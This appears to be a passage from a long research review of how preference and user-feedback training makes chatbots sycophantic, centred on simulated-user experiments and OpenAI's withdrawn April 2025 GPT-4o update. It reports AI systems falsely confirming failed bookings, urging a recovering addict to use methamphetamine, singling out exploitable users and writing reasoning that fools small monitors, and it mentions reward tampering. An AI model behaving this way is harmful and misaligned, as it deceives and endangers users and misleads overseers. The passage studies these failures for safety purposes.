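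Weakly held choices add noise to the data, and Wu measured the effect of noise by reversing some of the labels. Reversing 10% lowered a small reward model's accuracy on test pairs by 0.9 points, which a developer could easily miss. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers fell by half when about 16% of the labels were wrong, though in a larger model this took about 33%. Errors in the closest comparisons did far more damage than errors in the clear ones. With half the labels reversed at random, the data contained no information about preferences. When Wu used a reward model trained on that data to pick the best of 64 answers, the picks were no better than random ones, although their scores kept rising as the number of answers grew.

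### Replacing the raters with AI

An AI judge doesn't get tired or rush through paid work, but someone still has to tell it what to reward. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether well-meant instructions can reintroduce a bias toward sycophantic answers. From a list of 3,602 values, they selected 20 that seemed likely to have this effect, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They then asked Claude Opus to write a grading rubric for each, without mentioning sycophancy.

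Some of the rubrics rewarded sycophancy almost explicitly. The supportiveness rubric rewarded answers that "validate [the user's] views". Under the social harmony rubric, the judge had to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

For each value, the researchers trained one copy of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on a rubric that emphasised the value and another on a rubric that emphasised its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, the models trained on the values wrongly agreed with users in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposites and 37.9% for a model whose judge had neutral instructions. The difference between the two groups was modest, but it was in the same direction for all 20 values and was still growing, from 0.3 points at step 10 to 1.7 at step 500 and 3.0 at step 1,000.

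The researchers picked these values to produce an effect, and 20 values chosen at random had effects in both directions. The experiment therefore shows that replacing people with AI can bring the bias back, but not that it usually does. A rubric is easier to fix than a rater's taste, because a developer can read it and delete the line about avoiding corrections.

Wu tested AI judges too, by telling 15 models that they had chosen the answer they had in fact rejected. Nine almost always objected, but several of them relied on rereading their own explanation. When Wu's procedure recorded only DeepSeek-R1's choice and not its reasons, the model accepted 51.7% of the false claims about its choice, up from 1.5%. Open disagreement was even more effective. When the experimenter said that the other answer was much better and asked the judge to reconsider, the typical model gave in 91% of the time.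 This weakness matters less in ordinary training, where nobody argues with the judge after its verdict. It would matter if the judge read a conversation in which the user was already pressing a view.

AI judges can also make a model less sycophantic if they are asked a different question. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies requests for personal advice, which often have no correct answer to check against. A model lists other people the situation affects, such as a partner or a colleague, and judges whether each would find a proposed answer acceptable. Training then favours answers that neither the user nor any of these people would veto.

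Across four models, this training cut the average gap between how often the model and human advisers endorsed the user's actions from 17.8 to 8.0 percentage points. In conflicts where an online crowd had decided that the user was in the wrong, the model sided with the user 34% of the time, down from 75%. No human rated any answer during training, and the same model served as both student and judge. Training on human votes might have increased sycophancy instead. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite evidence that users rate sycophantic models as better and trust them more.

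### Sycophancy that raters didn't create

Some of a model's bias comes from sources other than its raters, and the clearest evidence concerns length. The preference for longer answers was strongest in RLCD, where no person had made the choices. The reward model that Wu trained on random labels also tended to score longer answers higher, with a rank correlation of 0.39.

Singhal and colleagues also tested whether an imbalance in the data explained the long answers, by removing comparisons until longer and shorter answers won equally often. On Stack, the policy's answers then averaged 148 tokens instead of 257, and the AI judges preferred them. On RLCD, however, the reward model still favoured length almost as strongly as before.

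The evidence is less clear for agreement, because none of these studies trained otherwise identical models on preference data with and without the bias. Sharma and colleagues came closest by following Claude 2 through reinforcement learning. The model was already sycophantic at the start, so its earlier training on ordinary text and example answers had probably contributed. During reinforcement learning, it became more likely to tailor its feedback to the user's tastes and to repeat the user's mistakes.

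Their other tests gave mixed results. When they used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an older model, the chosen answers repeated users' mistakes less often and gave in less to users' wrong suggestions. But the reward model did even better when they added a request for truthful answers to the start of each conversation it scored. Human raters aren't solely responsible for its faults, because it learned from both their judgements of helpfulness and AI judgements of harmlessness.

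Sharma and colleagues argue that if the reward model had strongly discouraged sycophancy, reinforcement learning would have removed it. The evidence supports this better than the stronger claim that raters create sycophancy. A model can learn the habit of agreeing from human conversation, and training won't remove it if raters don't penalise it enough.

A finished model can also become more sycophantic without any further training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of the user before a question, as a chatbot's memory feature might. The rate at which the models wrongly agreed with the user rose by an average of 7 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Profiles of somebody else made little difference. Earlier feedback may have trained the models to respond to clues about the user.

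## Chatbots trained on the thumbs-up of simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024; published at ICLR 2025) trained small chatbots on approval from users simulated by other language models. The chatbots learned to encourage drug use and theft, and to confirm bookings that had failed. When only a few users rewarded harmful encouragement, a chatbot learned to pick out those users from clues about them, and to give harmful encouragement only to them while treating everyone else well.

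Companies have good reasons to train on user feedback, which is free, plentiful, and a measure of customer satisfaction. But it also gives the policy information about its judge, because a user's messages, and any notes the chatbot keeps about them, describe the person who will rate its answer. With hired raters, the policy usually has no such information, so it can only learn tricks that work on raters in general.

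### Training on one thumb at a time

Standard RLHF requires two answers to the same prompt, and a thumbs-up concerns only one. Williams and colleagues therefore used Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method that Ethayarajh and colleagues designed for single labels and named after two psychologists. For each rated answer y to a prompt x, KTO calculates how much likelier the answer has become under the policy π than under a reference version π₀:

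u = log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x))

Apart from some weights, training then tries to increase one of two quantities:

- for a thumbs-up: sigmoid(β(u − z))
- for a thumbs-down: sigmoid(β(z − u))

Here β is a positive number the designers choose, and z is the policy's average drift from the reference version. This average replaces the missing second answer. An answer with a thumbs-up should gain more probability than the average and one with a thumbs-down less, so each label can be used by itself.

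The policy in the main experiments was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. In each round, it held a new batch of conversations with a second model, which played the user and rated the replies from 1 to 10. The conversations started from situations that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations counted as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. One pass of KTO on these examples produced the policy for the next round, and the rounds continued until the ratings stopped rising.

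Nothing in this loop asks for deception, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

### What the simulated users rewarded

Williams and colleagues chose four settings in which they expected trouble.

| Setting | What earned high ratings | What the policy learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | support for a harmful habit | to encourage the habit, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking | no mention of errors | to claim success or steer the user away from booking |
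| Advice on a risky act | a user who had tried it and enjoyed it | to leave out the risks |
| Political questions | agreement with the user's ideology | to agree with even extreme views |

One simulated user in the therapy-talk setting was a pharmacist with a gambling habit who was considering selling medicine from work and replacing it after a win. The trained chatbot called this borrowing and advised her on how to avoid getting caught.

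Users in the advice setting were undecided about doing something, such as trying online bingo. A model estimated how likely each user was to go ahead, and the program used that probability to pick the outcome at random. Users who went ahead had a good time and tended to rate the rest of the conversation more highly, so the policy could raise its ratings by getting users to go ahead, as well as by saying pleasant things. GPT-4o-mini simulated these users because Llama, which simulated the users in the other three settings, had not been realistic enough.

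Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful. A simpler method, which trained models to imitate only the best-rated conversations, gave similar results more slowly.

### A booking that never went through

The booking assistant reports on its own work, a case that Lang and colleagues' model of partial observability left out. In one conversation, a user wants three tickets to the musical *Hamilton* for their parents' anniversary. The assistant asks for the date and the theatre, then calls a search tool, which returns an error because it can't reach its database. The tool fails every time in this setting, and the user sees only the assistant's next message.

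The assistant's instructions forbade it to give ticket details that hadn't come from a successful call. They also said that users wouldn't know about an error unless the assistant mentioned it. The simulated user's instructions included the line "The user doesn't like errors."

Suppose an honest report of the failure gets a 3 and a false confirmation gets a 9. The honest reply will then probably be labelled thumbs-down and the false one thumbs-up, so both labels push the policy towards lying. A real customer would discover the failure at the theatre, but by then the rating would already be in the training data.

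The policy learned to give replies that hid booking errors from the user. Most blatantly, it confirmed bookings that had failed. It also learned to question the trip, asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. In other conversations it kept asking for details as if it had never tried to book.

### When 2% of users can be exploited

No user can see that the booking failed, so any user can be fooled about it. Therapy conversations are different because many people with a drug problem would rather hear a hard truth than encouragement. Williams and colleagues therefore split the therapy users into those who were exploitable and those who were not. Claude gave the exploitable users traits such as dependence on the chatbot's advice, and the others traits such as independence. The rating model's instructions said that the exploitable users wanted approval for their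 habit and that the others wanted the chatbot to talk them out of it. The policy could read the traits in notes like those a chatbot's memory feature keeps.

Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the policy learned to encourage their habits while giving the others proper advice. It treated exploitable users about as badly as it did when they were far more common.

The researchers gave a trained chatbot two versions of the same simulated user, a restaurant owner called Pedro. He has been off methamphetamine for three days and asks whether a small dose would get him through the week. When the notes described Pedro as dependent on its guidance, the chatbot told him to take the drug. When they described him as willing to examine what his addiction did to his family, it praised him for staying clean and suggested exercise or meditation.

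This behaviour follows from the reward. A policy that encouraged everyone would lose approval from 98% of users, and one that encouraged nobody would lose it from the other 2%, so a policy has to tell the two groups apart to win approval from both.

In a post also titled *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, the researchers argue that the number of exploitable users probably matters more than their share. A language model can learn about Paris even if Paris makes up much less than 5% of its training text. Selecting conversations with extreme ratings could also increase the influence of a small group of users. If the top sixteenth were chosen from all users' conversations pooled together, 2% of the conversations could supply up to 32% of the thumbs-up examples.

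Describing users as gullible might have made the task too easy, so the researchers tried other clues, making half of the users exploitable. In one version, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, which was red for exploitable users and blue for the rest. The policy learned the harmful behaviour faster than before, perhaps because a safety-trained model is more careful with someone it knows to be gullible. In another version, both groups began with identical messages, so the policy could tell them apart only by their later replies. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with exploitable users and 20% of those with the others, so its mistakes in telling users apart harmed people who had never rewarded such answers.

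### How averages hide the harm

Suppose 2% of users are exploitable, and a policy harms 80% of them and nobody else. Only 1.6% of its conversations are then harmful, so a reviewer who read 100 at random would have about a one in five chance of finding no harmful ones. Average user satisfaction would look better than before training, because the policy now also pleases the exploitable users.

Standard tests can miss the problem completely because their prompts rarely contain the clue that triggers it. Williams and colleagues used Sharma and colleagues' sycophancy tests, which cover quiz questions and feedback on poems and arguments, and a test of how often a model completes sentences in a toxic way.

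When every user was exploitable, training on therapy conversations or political questions raised the sycophancy scores a little. Training on risky advice lowered them, even though the advice got worse. When 2% of therapy users were exploitable, the trained model scored the same as the original model.

These tests may still work for what they measure, because agreeing with a wrong quiz answer is a different fault from telling an addict to relapse. In the discussion below their post, the researchers guessed that adding an exploitable user's traits to each test prompt would produce much worse scores. Developers could do this easily if they knew which traits to add, but they probably wouldn't think to try a trait like the user's favourite colour.

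### Safety data and a second model as filter

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harm by mixing ordinary safety examples from two datasets, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, into every round. Even when safety data made up 75% of the training examples, it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. In therapy talk it improved the test scores, which could give a developer false confidence. A likely reason is that the safety examples, like the tests, don't feature the users the policy has learned to exploit. The policy can behave well on all of them without changing how it treats those users.

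The other remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini read each conversation and remove it from the training data if the chatbot's behaviour was harmful. The researchers tried a short instruction, a long list of principles and a five-point scale of harm, and also tried using the rejected conversations as thumbs-down examples. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly the best, and it failed in two ways.

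In the booking setting, the filter stopped the false confirmations because it could see the failed tool call and its instructions gave hiding errors from the user as an example of deception. But the policy learned to talk users out of booking instead, and the filter missed this subtler behaviour. In one conversation, a user who wanted to fly to Bali had mentioned a fear of the temple monkeys. When the researchers had the policy write out a plan before replying, it planned to suggest dates or destinations with fewer monkeys. Users who are talked out of a trip may never learn that the search failed, whereas they would eventually discover a false confirmation.

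In therapy talk, the filter recognised most of the harmful conversations and was rejecting almost all of them by the end of training, but the policy still became harmful. Among the conversations that passed, slightly more indulgent replies got higher ratings than slightly firmer ones, and the policy extended this pattern to replies far worse than any it had trained on. So a developer can delete every clearly harmful example and still end up with a harmful policy, if the more harmful of the remaining examples are rated higher. The same filter would be more useful after training, when it could block bad replies before users saw them, but it would still miss much of the steering in the booking and advice settings.

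### Reasoning that justifies what training rewarded

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers hope to spot bad behaviour by reading it. Williams and colleagues tested this on a therapy policy from a training run in which 10% of users were exploitable. The policy had answered without written reasoning during training, but afterwards the researchers asked it to examine its motives in writing before each reply.

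The reasoning almost always presented the harmful advice as good for the user. In an extreme test, the notes described thousands of doctors as certain that the user would die if he took methamphetamine, but only one of 20 replies advised against it. In another, the policy wrote that "the doctors are wrong, and I am right". In rare cases, the reasoning openly described exploiting the user's dependence. Williams and colleagues call the usual pattern *motivated reasoning*, after people's habit of finding arguments for conclusions they already favour.

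This is weak evidence of an intention to manipulate. The policy was instructed to keep asking why it wanted something until it reached the "root" of its motivation, so it was bound to produce some motive. Written reasoning also doesn't always reflect the process that produced the answer. The experiment does show that training on answers alone can change the reasoning a model writes, and that this reasoning rarely corrects the behaviour.

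*The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (Howe and Carroll, 2025) studied the pattern more systematically. Howe and Carroll trained the same Llama model with KTO, this time having it write out its reasoning, and then gave it principles that contradicted its training. For example, a model rewarded for recommending immediate payoffs was given principles that favoured waiting. As training progressed, the models followed the principles less and increasingly reinterpreted them to fit what they had learned to do.

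Howe and Carroll also asked a small model to monitor the answers. It correctly rejected some answers when it saw them alone, but increasingly approved them when it also saw the reasoning. A more capable monitor was rarely fooled, but companies often prefer small monitors because they are fast and cheap.

### How much can simulated users prove?

A critic could object that the researchers built the weakness into the experiment, and that the policy merely learned what their instructions had put there. They told the rating model that exploitable users wanted approval for their habits. They also made every booking fail and every risky act turn out well, and reminded the booking assistant that users couldn't see errors.

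Williams and colleagues accept that parts of the set-up are unrealistic, but reply that they wanted to show that such behaviour *can* emerge, not to estimate how often it does. They consider the 2% result their best defence, because it requires only that a few real users reward harmful answers. An experiment with real addicts would also have been unethical.

The reply works for that limited claim. It wasn't obvious beforehand that a simple training method would overcome a model's safety training, or that the model would learn to tell two kinds of user apart. But the 2% result assumes that some people are exploitable and that, like the simulated users, they all rate their conversations, consistently reward harm and have recognisable traits. Real users rarely rate conversations, and their reasons for doing so vary.

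The researchers also cite Wen and colleagues' study as evidence from real people, but that evidence is weaker now that the re-examination has found serious faults in the study's reading task. They also note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. That training may have contributed, but companion apps also attract more lonely and troubled users than other products do.

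Later evidence makes the premise more plausible. *Who's in Charge?* looked for conversations with Claude that could distort a person's beliefs, value judgements or actions, and examined how users rated them. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to do so received a thumbs-up more often than average. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. The study is observational, and users may have liked something else about the conversations, but real users do sometimes give a thumbs-up to the kind of answer that the simulated users rewarded.

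The closest test with real users produced a much milder kind of gaming. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a version of Meta's chatbot partly on the heart reactions that people attach to messages. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the most strongly trained version received 28% more hearts than the baseline, although hearts remained rare, at about one message in 800. Its helpfulness, as scored by a separate model, fell by 16%. It also said goodbye more often, because people often leave a heart at the end of a chat. The share of its messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and when one user typed gibberish, the chatbot kept saying goodbye.

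Han and colleagues also rewarded helpfulness and safety, which together had more than three times the weight of the hearts. Williams and colleagues' main runs rewarded only approval. This difference may explain why Han and colleagues' chatbot became gushing instead of dangerous. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, which probably attract many of the more dependent users. But Han and colleagues broke their results down by type of conversation, not by type of user, so the averages could hide different treatment of a small group.

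Tricks that work on a simulated audience can also work on people. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Real people then preferred one trained model's sales pitches to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). Training raised the share of that model's pitches that misrepresented the product only from 2.3% to 2.6%, so false claims probably don't explain most of its added appeal.

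### Whether gaming spreads to other tasks

A policy that learns to game one kind of feedback might do the same elsewhere. Williams and colleagues found that harmful behaviour carried over easily to new topics within a setting, and sometimes to a different setting. The policy trained to give risky advice consistently lied about bookings, although it had never been trained on booking tasks. The transfer was uneven, and all four settings reward telling users what they want to hear, so the behaviour was spreading between closely related tasks.

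In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues trained models on a sequence of tasks that began with sycophancy, then tested whether the models would go on to the more serious behavior of tampering with their own reward. The models did so, but very rarely.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), models that learned to cheat on programming tests all scored 0% on the study's main test for broader harmful behaviour. But one model, from OpenAI's o3-mini family, became more deceptive about its use of tools as training went on, while a comparison model became less so. Although the cheating models exploited automatic checks rather than human approval, this deception resembles that of a booking assistant that hides a failed tool call.

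## The ChatGPT update withdrawn in April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, after adding a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to its training. This signal was much like the one in the simulated-user experiments, but ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people so heavily that OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company explained what had gone wrong in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and the longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May.

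OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. It didn't announce the update, because it expected the change to be subtle. By Sunday, staff could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

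OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the updated model "too sycophantic and annoying", as Goldman (2025) reported in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*. More seriously, OpenAI said the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The company gave no example conversations and did not say how often this happened.

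### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, which cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The weight given to each signal affects how the model behaves. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its "primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check". It adds that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, which probably made the shift larger.

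Some invented numbers show how this could work. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.3 points above a flattering one, the user signal scores the flattering one 0.6 points higher, and the two weights add up to 1. If w is the weight on the user signal, the flattering answer leads by:

0.6w − 0.3(1 − w) = 0.9w − 0.3

This is positive when w is above one third. The last column of the table comes from the formula for the optimal policy, assuming a drift penalty λ of 0.1 and a model that flattered half the time before training.

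| Weight on the user signal | Flattering answer's lead | Flattering answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.30 | 5% |
| 0.2 | −0.12 | 23% |
| 0.4 | +0.06 | 65% |

Two changes that each moved a fifth of the weight might look harmless separately but together make flattery the usual answer. That fits OpenAI's statement that each change had looked beneficial individually. But in this example the first change alone raises flattery from 5% to 23%, so a test for sycophancy would have given some warning.

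The explanation is plausible, but it comes from OpenAI itself, which called it an "early assessment". The company didn't publish an ablation, which would retrain the model without one of the changes and compare the results. It also didn't disclose the weights or the amount of feedback. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the thumbs signal would have caused the problem by itself, or whether the other changes would have caused it without that signal.

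The role of memory is even less certain. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* stated without that caveat that memory had made the effect stronger. That may be true, since Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found that a short profile of the user made most models wrongly agree more often. However, they didn't test this update.

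It is unclear how new the thumbs signal was. Commenting on OpenAI's second post, Willison (2025) was surprised that the company had apparently never trained on this data in this way before, despite collecting it for years. But in its first post, OpenAI described thumbs data as part of how it generally teaches its models. The signal that OpenAI called "additional" in the second post may have been a new use of feedback that already played some part in training.

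### How the checks failed

OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared questions, covered mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. None of the tests required for release tracked sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work wasn't yet part of the release process. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly dealt with malicious users rather than people seeking praise for a bad business plan.

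Expert testers also spent time talking to the model, in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Some said it felt slightly off. According to OpenAI, they didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Because small trials with real users had given good results, the company released the update despite the testers' misgivings, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

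The warning sounds much clearer in a New York Times investigation, syndicated as Hill and Valentino-DeVries's *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025). According to The Decoder's summary, the team responsible for the chatbot's tone tried a version labelled "HH", found it too sycophantic and advised against releasing it, but management released it because people in the trials came back more often. The reporters interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, according to the extract in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*.

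The two accounts differ on whether anyone identified the specific problem. If the Times is right, OpenAI's post understates how much its staff knew. In both accounts, people noticed something wrong but were overruled because of a metric.

The A/B test results were never good evidence against sycophancy. OpenAI gave some users the new model and others the old one, then compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between paired answers, and patterns of use. But the update had been trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model that has learned to get thumbs-up ratings will do well in a test that counts them, whether it gets them through better answers or praise. Testing the model on questions that contain known false beliefs would have been a more independent check.

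OpenAI hasn't fully explained why the problem became obvious within two days of the full release. It says only that it monitored early usage and internal signals, including user feedback. One possibility is that users liked each flattering reply enough to click approval, and tired of the flattery only after many conversations. OpenAI's first post suggests this explanation, since it blames too much focus on short-term feedback. Another possibility is that a minority strongly disliked the model. An average over a small trial can hide such a group, but millions of users include enough of these people for their complaints to be widely noticed. OpenAI hasn't published the data that would settle the question.

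According to The Decoder, the March version that OpenAI restored had problems with sycophancy too. The Decoder also reports that Altman had been getting worrying emails since that month from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them like nobody else. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking with ChatGPT, three of whom died. These cases are about ChatGPT in general, so an update that was live for a few days can't have caused them all.

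### Do people prefer to be flattered?

Controlled experiments suggest that the trial results weren't a fluke. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three, with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where users of a Reddit forum had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight turns. The sycophantic chatbot in that experiment endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial models do.

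The table gives the estimated effect of sycophantic advice compared with critical advice, in points on a seven-point scale.

| Experiment | Feeling of being right | Willingness to make amends | Rated quality of the advice | Likelihood of returning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral style | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 | +0.83 |
| Imagined dispute, labelled human or AI | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 | +0.96 |
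| Real conflict, live chat | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 | +0.61 |

People rated the sycophantic advice more highly, even though it made them less willing to apologise. When they wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received critical advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received sycophantic advice. Cheng and colleagues suggest this is partly because the sycophantic replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often.

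A half-point preference in quality is small, but training can turn small preferences into strong tendencies. Participants trusted a reply less when they believed it came from an AI system, but the reply changed their judgement just as much. Many described the sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest".

The main weakness of these experiments is that they compare endorsement with disapproval and have no neutral condition. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies, but people often took them as agreement. The ratings could therefore mean that people like flattery or only that they dislike criticism.

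*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) gives some support to the explanation that users dislike criticism. It compared an objective chatbot with a mildly sycophantic one, a strongly sycophantic one and an unmodified baseline. Users rated the objective chatbot lowest on respect and satisfaction. Average satisfaction was 3.76 for the objective version and 4.41 for the baseline, and trust was 3.73 against 4.26. But the baseline didn't differ significantly from either sycophantic version, perhaps because ordinary chatbots are already quite agreeable. In Cheng and colleagues' survey, 11 models sided with the user in 51% of the cases where the Reddit forum had found the user in the wrong. If so, training on user ratings might not make an ordinary chatbot much more flattering, but a company that corrected the flattery would get lower ratings.

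In one of the studies in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. They liked its company rather than its advice, and a thumbs-up doesn't show which of the two a user liked. Over 45% of the participants preferred one of the other chatbots, so a single default based on the majority would disappoint many people.

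### True examples, false confidence

Sycophancy can mislead people without false statements. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) studied this with a task in which people tried to discover a hidden rule about numbers. Suppose the rule is "any increasing sequence" and someone guesses "even numbers that go up by two". A sycophantic chatbot could offer 4, 6, 8 and then 10, 12, 14. Both sequences fit the true rule, but they also fit the guess, so they give the person no reason to doubt it.

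In the paper's model, d is an example and h\* is the user's hypothesis. The user assumes that examples come from the distribution p(d | true process), but the chatbot draws them from p(d | h\*). A perfectly rational user would become more confident with each example, because they would expect to see confirming examples if the hypothesis were right. That added confidence would be unwarranted, because the chatbot would supply confirming examples even if the hypothesis were wrong.

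In the experiment, sycophantic answers made people less likely to discover the rule and more confident in their guesses. Random examples of the true rule worked better because some of them contradicted what people expected. Even a GPT model with no instruction to flatter raised people's confidence by an average of 5.4 points between the first and third rounds.

People could discount flattery if they noticed it, but they can know that models flatter users without recognising it in their own conversations. Dan Jurafsky, the senior author of Cheng and colleagues' study, told Stanford (2026) that users know that models flatter them. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), however, novices worked on problem-solving tasks with a more and a less sycophantic chatbot and mostly didn't notice the difference. One participant got poor results with the more sycophantic chatbot and blamed their own uninformed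 questions. Another still believed a mistaken theory about a machine-learning problem after the less sycophantic chatbot disagreed with it, and rated that chatbot as unreliable. In a product whose model is trained on user feedback, such a rating would count against the correct answer.

More encouragingly, participants in the study felt that the less sycophantic chatbot offered more alternative ideas and helped them improve more. Some users also test chatbots for flattery. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 Reddit posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025 for *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*. One user proposed deliberately weak business ideas to ChatGPT, and it supported them all. Others compared its answers with those of rival chatbots. But people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often wanted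 the affirmation and said it helped them. Because the researchers searched for words related to flattery, their sample contains the people most likely to have noticed it.

### What OpenAI changed and what users wanted back

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to treat behavioural faults, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch even if A/B tests looked good. It said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and publish notes even on small updates. In its first post, it had also promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback.

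Most of these promises are about how OpenAI decides whether to release a model, and only the last is about what it rewards in training. OpenAI doesn't say in either post whether it would keep the thumbs signal. Better tests can stop a bad update, but if training still rewards flattery, developers will have to keep catching it in testing before release.

When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* claimed significant advances in "minimizing sycophancy". On a fixed set of messages resembling real traffic, the new main model scored 0.052, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o, where lower is better. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a LessWrong commentary that quotes these figures, welcomes the improvement but reasonably warns that suppressing obvious flattery could lead to flattery that people don't notice.

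OpenAI had removed GPT-4o for most users at the same time, and many of them objected. Protests began within hours under the hashtag #Keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from nine days that month. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion or friend, and 13% described depending on it for work. Others objected mainly to losing the choice of model. One user wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to". OpenAI restored paying users' access to GPT-4o within days.

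The evidence doesn't establish that people wanted a flattering model back. The posts came from just 381 accounts, and the model the users missed was not the withdrawn April update. Warmth is also different from agreement. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, a warm, human-like style had no significant effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, while endorsing their actions had a large effect. A company could in principle keep the friendly tone and drop the endorsement.

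The protests cast doubt on long-term satisfaction as a remedy. The protesters had used GPT-4o for months, and some loved it. If the model had been bad for any of them, a measure of lasting satisfaction might have missed the harm.

OpenAI later took steps to improve how ChatGPT handles sensitive conversations, but it still had a commercial reason to please users. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) reports that in September 2025, OpenAI said ChatGPT could send sensitive conversations to a reasoning model whichever model the user had picked. An update on 3 October, made with the help of more than 170 mental health experts, reduced unsatisfactory responses to people in distress by 65 to 80%, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025). That same month, The Decoder reports, the company brought back a warmer tone, and the head of ChatGPT set a goal of 5% more daily users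 by the end of the year.

In its notice of GPT-4o's final retirement from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, OpenAI (2026) wrote that feedback from GPT-4o's supporters had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Users can now adjust the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm. OpenAI didn't say whether the feedback entered training as a reward or whether staff read it and used it to make design decisions, the distinction that mattered in April 2025. It also said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. On a service of ChatGPT's size, that could still be hundreds of thousands of people. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some of them had begun building their own versions.

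Other companies also publish sycophancy scores. Anthropic reports that its Claude 4.5 models score 70 to 85% lower than Claude Opus 4.1 on a public test set, according to *R0057/2026-04-01/C018* (2026), an online fact-check of company announcements. Such figures show progress on each company's chosen test, but they don't allow comparisons between companies or show how often real users get a flattering answer when they need a critical one.

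In its 2026 system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI estimates how often a new model's responses would violate its content policies in real traffic. It warns that traffic changes over time and that tests can't fully reproduce real conditions, but says that earlier estimates could predict whether a model would cause a very large increase in violations. These estimates don't cover flattery, but a similar one for sycophancy would have been useful in April 2025 because it wouldn't have depended on whether users liked the answers.

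## Models that point out flaws to the rater

Besides testing models before release, developers can improve the judgements used in training by giving the rater a second model that points out flaws in the first model's work.

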